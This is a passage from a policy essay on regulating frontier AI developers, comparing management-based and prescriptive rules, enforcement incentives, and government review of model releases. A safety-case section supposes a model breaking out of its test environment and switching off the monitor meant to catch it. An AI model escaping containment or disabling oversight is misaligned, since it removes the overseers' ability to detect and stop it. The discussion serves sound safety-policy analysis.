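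A legislature could raise the penalty only for concealment, or promise a much lower penalty to companies that report promptly. A judge in any of the three states could already treat an unreported breach as more severe, but no statute mentions a lower penalty for reporting, so a company deciding whether to report can't count on one.

Yearly audits and complete logs would do more than raising every fine, because a better chance of detection could make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it, and larger fines would not. If the fines for the breach and the silence were equal, and the state had an even chance of discovering the incident and winning its case, reporting and hiding would cost the company the same on average. With any better chance, reporting would cost less. At even odds, the fine needed to deter the $10 million breach would also fall from $100 million to $20 million. A developer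 would still have a reason to promise less, since every promise would be riskier to break.

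## Should the law set detailed rules or leave risk management to the developer?

The state laws let developers write their own safety protocols, which gives them a reason to promise little. Legislators could remove that reason by writing the rules themselves, as they do for seat belts and drinking water. But they would have to know which rules work, and nobody knows that yet for many of the dangers of frontier models.

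*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which the government intervenes in a firm's work. A law could address the theft of model weights, for example, at any of these stages.

A law can prescribe specific safeguards, such as requiring every developer to encrypt its model weights and have two employees approve each copy. Officials would then check that the developer had these safeguards in place, whether or not the safeguards would prevent theft.

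A law can instead require a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might have a government team spend three months trying to steal the model's weights, and fine the developer if the team succeeds.

Under management-based regulation, the developer must work out who might steal the weights, choose its own defences, write them down and follow the plan. SB 53, the laws modelled on it and most of the EU's Code of Practice work this way, although the Code's long list of security measures comes close to prescribing safeguards.

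### When does each design work?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the harm, or a close proxy for it, and on how much the regulated firms differ from each other and change over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results easy to measure | Prescribed safeguards or required results | Required results |
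| Results hard to measure | Prescribed safeguards | Management-based regulation |

The results of AI safety work are hard to measure. A regulator can't wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them, and a model may have dangerous abilities that a test fails to detect.

The other condition, variety, is only partly met. Coglianese and Lazer developed their theory from industries with enormous variety. One US rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to sewage works, and no official could know the weak points of each. Perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models, and they train them by broadly similar methods and worry about the same few disasters. But the technology changes from year to year, so the theory supports flexibility mainly for the parts of risk management that keep changing.

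A regulator can also apply the analysis to each part of a problem. Good practice for encrypting files and logging who opens them changes slowly, so a law could prescribe both. The time a company takes to respond to an alarm is easy to measure, so a law could set a limit. A threshold for dangerous biological ability is neither stable nor easy to measure, so it is probably better left to the developer's own plan.

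Regulators can also afford closer supervision because there are so few companies. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved every fish processor's safety plan in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had less money for the job, looked at plans only afterwards. A state could review a dozen AI protocols before they took effect without hiring many people, though it would need reviewers who could tell a good protocol from a bad one.

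### The case for leaving the choice to the developer

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If a law passed in 2023 had required developers to use a particular set of biology questions to decide whether a model was dangerous, specialists would still be running those questions. Yet Anthropic found that its models soon passed most quick tests of this kind, which then revealed little about the real risk. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm required to install one technology has less reason to look for a better one.

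Developers also know things that officials don't, such as how the model failed in training and which of their own systems it can reach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Governor Newsom's working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of consumer products and energy to argue for combining industry expertise with independent checks. The group also points to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, which is a good reason to be cautious about writing tests into law.

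Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Companies try different practices and disclose the results, and legislators later write better rules, so the flexibility is supposed to be temporary. This is a persuasive defence of a first law, but it depends on companies disclosing enough for anyone to learn from, and SB 53 lets a company summarise its test results in a sentence or two.

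Employees may also cooperate more with management-based rules, because they are more likely to think a rule is reasonable if their own company wrote it, and less likely to look for a way around it.

### The case for detailed rules

The people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that would lose money by fixing them. Coglianese and Lazer use a small calculation to show how a duty to follow a plan can discourage a company from looking for hazards.

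In an AI version of their example, a developer is deciding whether to study a possible weakness in its model. It sees a 10% chance that the study will lead to an improvement worth $1 million to the company. It sees another 10% chance that the study will reveal a danger that its protocol would oblige it to fix, at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the study is:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

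The company would pay any price below $100,000 for the study if it could ignore the findings, but because it must act on them, it would decline the study even if it were free. A law that enforces plans must therefore also require companies to search for hazards, and specify the search in enough detail that a half-hearted one doesn't comply. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine four named risks. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, which leaves them much more room to avoid looking for hazards.

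Coglianese and Lazer also warn that when a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, inspectors can't apply it consistently, and some inspectors will let firms exploit the ambiguity. But a very specific planning rule removes the flexibility that was the reason for requiring a plan.

Common rules would make companies easier to compare. If one developer reports that its model is below "High" and another that its model is in "tier 2", a hospital choosing between them learns almost nothing. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, favors a transparency-first approach but still wants more uniformity than the state laws provide. He calls for a national standard for outside audits and a shared scale for scoring a model's risks, like the one security specialists use for software flaws, with a predefined government response at each level. His position therefore allows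 for fairly detailed rules about what happens after someone finds a danger.

Critics of SB 53 want stricter requirements. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project has complained that the law's minimum requirements are too low. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers keep publishing their own protocols, but would require those protocols to meet federal standards and have government examiners check them.

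Both sides can accept that developers know more than officials and have worse incentives, but they disagree about which matters more. Knowledge probably matters more when choosing a biology test, while incentives matter more when deciding whether to release a model that has failed it, because by then the company knows about the danger and may still be unwilling to delay the release.

### A ban on unreasonable risk

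The bans on unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have controlled that decision directly.

American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. A developer acts unreasonably if it skips a precaution when:

C < r × L

Skipping a precaution is unreasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the amount the precaution reduces its probability. Suppose a developer could spend another month on safeguards, at a cost of $100 million, to guard against a $100 billion disaster. If the month lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200, it prevents an expected loss of $500 million, and releasing the model early is unreasonable. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 2,000, it prevents an expected loss of only $50 million, and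 early release is reasonable. Developers can't reliably tell these two cases apart with current tests.

This uncertainty led Governor Hochul to complain that New York's bill lacked specificity. The legislature could have let a state agency publish examples of reasonable precautions instead of removing the ban.

Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored how a model was used. That is a fair criticism of the bill's paperwork requirements, which would have applied to every model above its size and cost thresholds, even one used to summarise emails. It is a weaker criticism of the bill's ban, which would have applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk.

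According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over SB 1047 helped turn later state bills, including those in California, New York and Michigan, away from liability and towards transparency. This shift was a real loss, because a general duty not to release dangerous models doesn't go out of date. But neither bill required officials to review models before release, so the duty would have worked mainly through fear of a lawsuit, and a company that sincerely thought its model was safe would have released it anyway.

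### What happened in older industries

#### Pollution plans

During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce it, without telling them how or by how much. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under such laws with the rest. The plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes so that they produced less pollution.

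This is better evidence than most regulators get, because the states without such laws provide a comparison. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also compares states, likewise finds strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes affect releases. But factories report their own releases, and a working paper with the same title points out that closer monitoring could push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

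Massachusetts had one of the best-known laws of this kind. Coglianese and Lazer report that the state's firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999. But they also report that toxic emissions fell faster than average in many New England states, including some without a comparable programme. The Massachusetts law kept firms' plans secret and didn't require firms to carry them out, but about 80% of the plants in one survey carried out at least some of their projects.

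They did so largely because buying less solvent saves money. Some AI precautions pay for themselves too, such as security that also protects customers' data, but delaying a profitable model does not. I expect the result for factories to hold for precautions that pay for themselves, and I see little reason to extend it to those that don't.

#### Food safety

In the late 1990s, US regulators began requiring meat and fish processors to identify the points where food could become contaminated, set a limit for each, and keep records. Salmonella in meat and poultry then fell by between about 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

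The plants' written safety plans were much less impressive. When the Department of Agriculture (USDA) examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had not finished analysing their hazards. The USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan, not whether it was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans.

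Food got safer even though most of the plans examined closely were deficient. One explanation is that an incomplete plan is still better than none. Another is that the USDA also tested meat for salmonella against a numerical limit, so it required a result as well as a plan. The figures don't show how much each contributed. This is a concern for AI regulators, because they can require similar plans but have no comparable test for catastrophic risk.

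#### BP's walruses

The federal Minerals Management Service approved BP's 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which ran to more than 500 pages. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife that might need protection, although none live there, and gave contact details for a scientist who had died in 2005.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a leak that, by the government's estimate, reached about 60,000 barrels a day. BP's spill response plan listed enough equipment to recover almost 500,000 barrels a day, but skimming boats picked up only about 3% of the oil. Members of Congress later found that four other oil companies had nearly identical plans. Three of those plans, like BP's, mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

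One notorious plan shows that neither length nor official approval proves that anyone has thought about the danger, though a single case can't show how often such plans fail. AI developers can also copy a template, and METR publishes a good one. To guard against plans copied without thought, a regulator could ask for a rehearsal in which someone simulates a model escaping on a Saturday night and times how long the staff take to shut it down.

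#### Data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) started with a flexible rule and later made it more specific. From 2003, its Safeguards Rule required mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans, and other non-bank financial firms to maintain reasonable security programmes suited to their size and business. In 2021, three years after a court rejected its vague order against LabMD, the FTC also required most of these firms to put a qualified person in charge, encrypt customer information, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and test their defences regularly.

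The commissioners adopted the new rule by three votes to two. The dissenters thought it too prescriptive and saw too little evidence that firms needed it. The rule does let firms replace multi-factor authentication with an equally good alternative if the person in charge approves it in writing.

The FTC lost faith in the "reasonable" standard, which is some evidence against that standard but doesn't show that the detailed rule prevented any thefts. By 2021 almost every security specialist recommended encryption and multi-factor authentication, so the FTC ran little risk of requiring the wrong safeguards. Few safeguards against a misaligned model have that kind of support yet, although the ones that protect model weights do.

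The FTC drew heavily on a regulation that New York's Department of Financial Services introduced in 2017. It requires banks and insurers to assess their own cyber risks but also to use certain controls, and to certify to the department each year that they complied. In 2021 the department fined National Securities, a brokerage firm that also sold insurance, $3 million. The firm had certified its compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Since 2023, a firm that can't truthfully certify must instead tell the department which requirements it missed, and its highest-ranking executive has to sign.

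A yearly certificate is the easiest of these ideas to carry over, because the RAISE Act's new office is in the same department and could probably require one under its power to consider further reporting requirements. An executive who signs has to ask somebody whether the statement is true, and can't later claim that nobody raised the matter. But a certificate that a developer's safeguards were "appropriate" would be nearly impossible to prove false. The department could prove its case against National Securities because a firm either has multi-factor authentication or doesn't.

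### Combining rules with discretion

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy frontier AI safely, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, it recommends that regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build their own expertise.

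They base this advice on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators lack expertise and information. The other assumptions are that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards, that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that if these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better from the start.

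Most of the assumptions behind Schuett and colleagues' advice still look right, but the American state laws follow only part of it. The advice was to give developers flexibility on the condition of close oversight, and the states granted the flexibility with little of the oversight. Their laws contain no general principle that a model must be safe, and neither California nor New York has anyone whose job is to judge whether a developer's practices are good enough.

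#### Minimums, guidance and standards

A legislature could set a few minimums and leave the rest to the protocol, as the USDA did by combining meat plants' safety plans with limits on salmonella. It would have to draft the minimums carefully, because an appeals court struck down the salmonella limit in 2001 on the grounds that it partly measured contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant. A legal limit on what a model can do might face a similar objection if others had downloaded the model and retrained it.

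Guidance is more flexible. The FDA publishes detailed advice on seafood safety that processors don't have to follow, but a processor that does something else must show scientifically that its method works. The EU's Code of Practice treats its security measures in much the same way. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, since it has the data. But cautious firms may treat the guidance as compulsory and stop experimenting.

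A law can also adopt standards that technical bodies write. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how their protocols incorporate such standards. Under ARI's proposal, accredited verifiers would use what they learn from inspecting companies to help shape the next round of federal standards. This is a practical way to tighten rules over time, because the people who see the failures help write the rules to address them. The process would need protection against the companies' influence, since developers employ many of the experts any standards body would want.

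#### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The regulator can reject the argument, but it doesn't prescribe the safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills. Its main claim is that the test won't harm anyone outside the company. It supports this with two further claims: the model can't get out of the test environment, and if it does, a monitor will alert staff in time to stop it. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, and a reviewer looks for the weakest part of the argument.

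One place to look is the connection between the claims. If the environment fails in 1 test in 100 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20, the chance of an unnoticed escape appears to be:

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

This is correct only if the failures are independent. A model capable enough to break out may also be able to switch off the monitor, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI relied on isolation and didn't run its monitors on the tests in question. In a safety case for those tests, the second claim would have been obviously missing. A checklist would also have caught this, but only if its author had thought to include monitoring.

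The justification that the Code of Practice requires for each model is close to a safety case. The AI Office receives it but doesn't have to accept it before the model goes on sale.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up in the few years before the crash, had missed the most important dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies could easily make the same mistake with a model that has been on sale for months, so a safety case needs a reviewer who tries to prove it wrong.

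### Should the government be able to block a model?

In early May 2026, after Anthropic had previewed its Mythos model, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before some frontier models were released. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. According to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June instead allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

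Within weeks, the government was controlling releases anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's best models under an export control order and a two-week restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* called this a de facto licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are". The framework was still secret in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. That month the White House and several leading companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

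The United States therefore already has something like a power to block models, but no law defines when officials may use it. Several proposals would give the power a clearer legal basis or limit it. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, would make review compulsory. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would eventually let private assessors do some of the work, but would have the government keep the authority to intervene.

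| Proposal | Who would judge the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, using classified tests | Nothing under the order itself, since developers take part voluntarily |
| Bailey | Federal agencies with early access | Take a predefined action for each level of risk, without taking control of releases |
| Third Way | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation or a private verifier | Keep a model that fails off the market |
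| ARI | Government examiners, later with approved private assessors | Act when the private assessors fail |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend development, release or internal use if catastrophe looks imminent |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |

Congress has not passed any of the federal bills on testing, suspending or shutting down dangerous systems (Tam, *United States*). The Great American AI Act, another House proposal, would require transparency and audits but suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

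In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejects both an FDA for AI and a hands-off approach. Ball doubts that one agency could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and fears that companies or their opponents would put political pressure on it. The second objection seems stronger to me. An agency could limit itself to a few catastrophic risks, as the state laws do, but it would find it harder to protect itself from a president who disliked a particular company.

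Weak tests are another problem. Suppose 2% of new models are too dangerous to release, and the government's tests catch 80% of those but also fail 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, officials would let 4 dangerous ones through and block 16 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about six in seven blocked models would be safe.

This might still be worthwhile. If a failed test means another month of work on safeguards, 98 mistakes would cause 98 months of delay, spread over many companies, in exchange for the chance to stop 16 possible disasters. But if no one has told developers how to pass, the delay can become indefinite. Ball complains that under the current system, officials with no standard to apply will always find it safer to refuse.

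De Mooy suggests a compromise borrowed from export control. For decades the government published the technical limits above which encryption products and computers came under its rules, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI by publishing the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keeping the test questions classified. Developers would then know the threshold but couldn't train their models on the answers.

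Blocking a training run is harder than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Some campaigners want to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether such a pause would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up the training software. He finds it more practical to require a developer to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them. Those questions are difficult, but a regulator could at least start by checking that the evaluation came first, since the company's logs would record when it finished and when the model began work on its successor.
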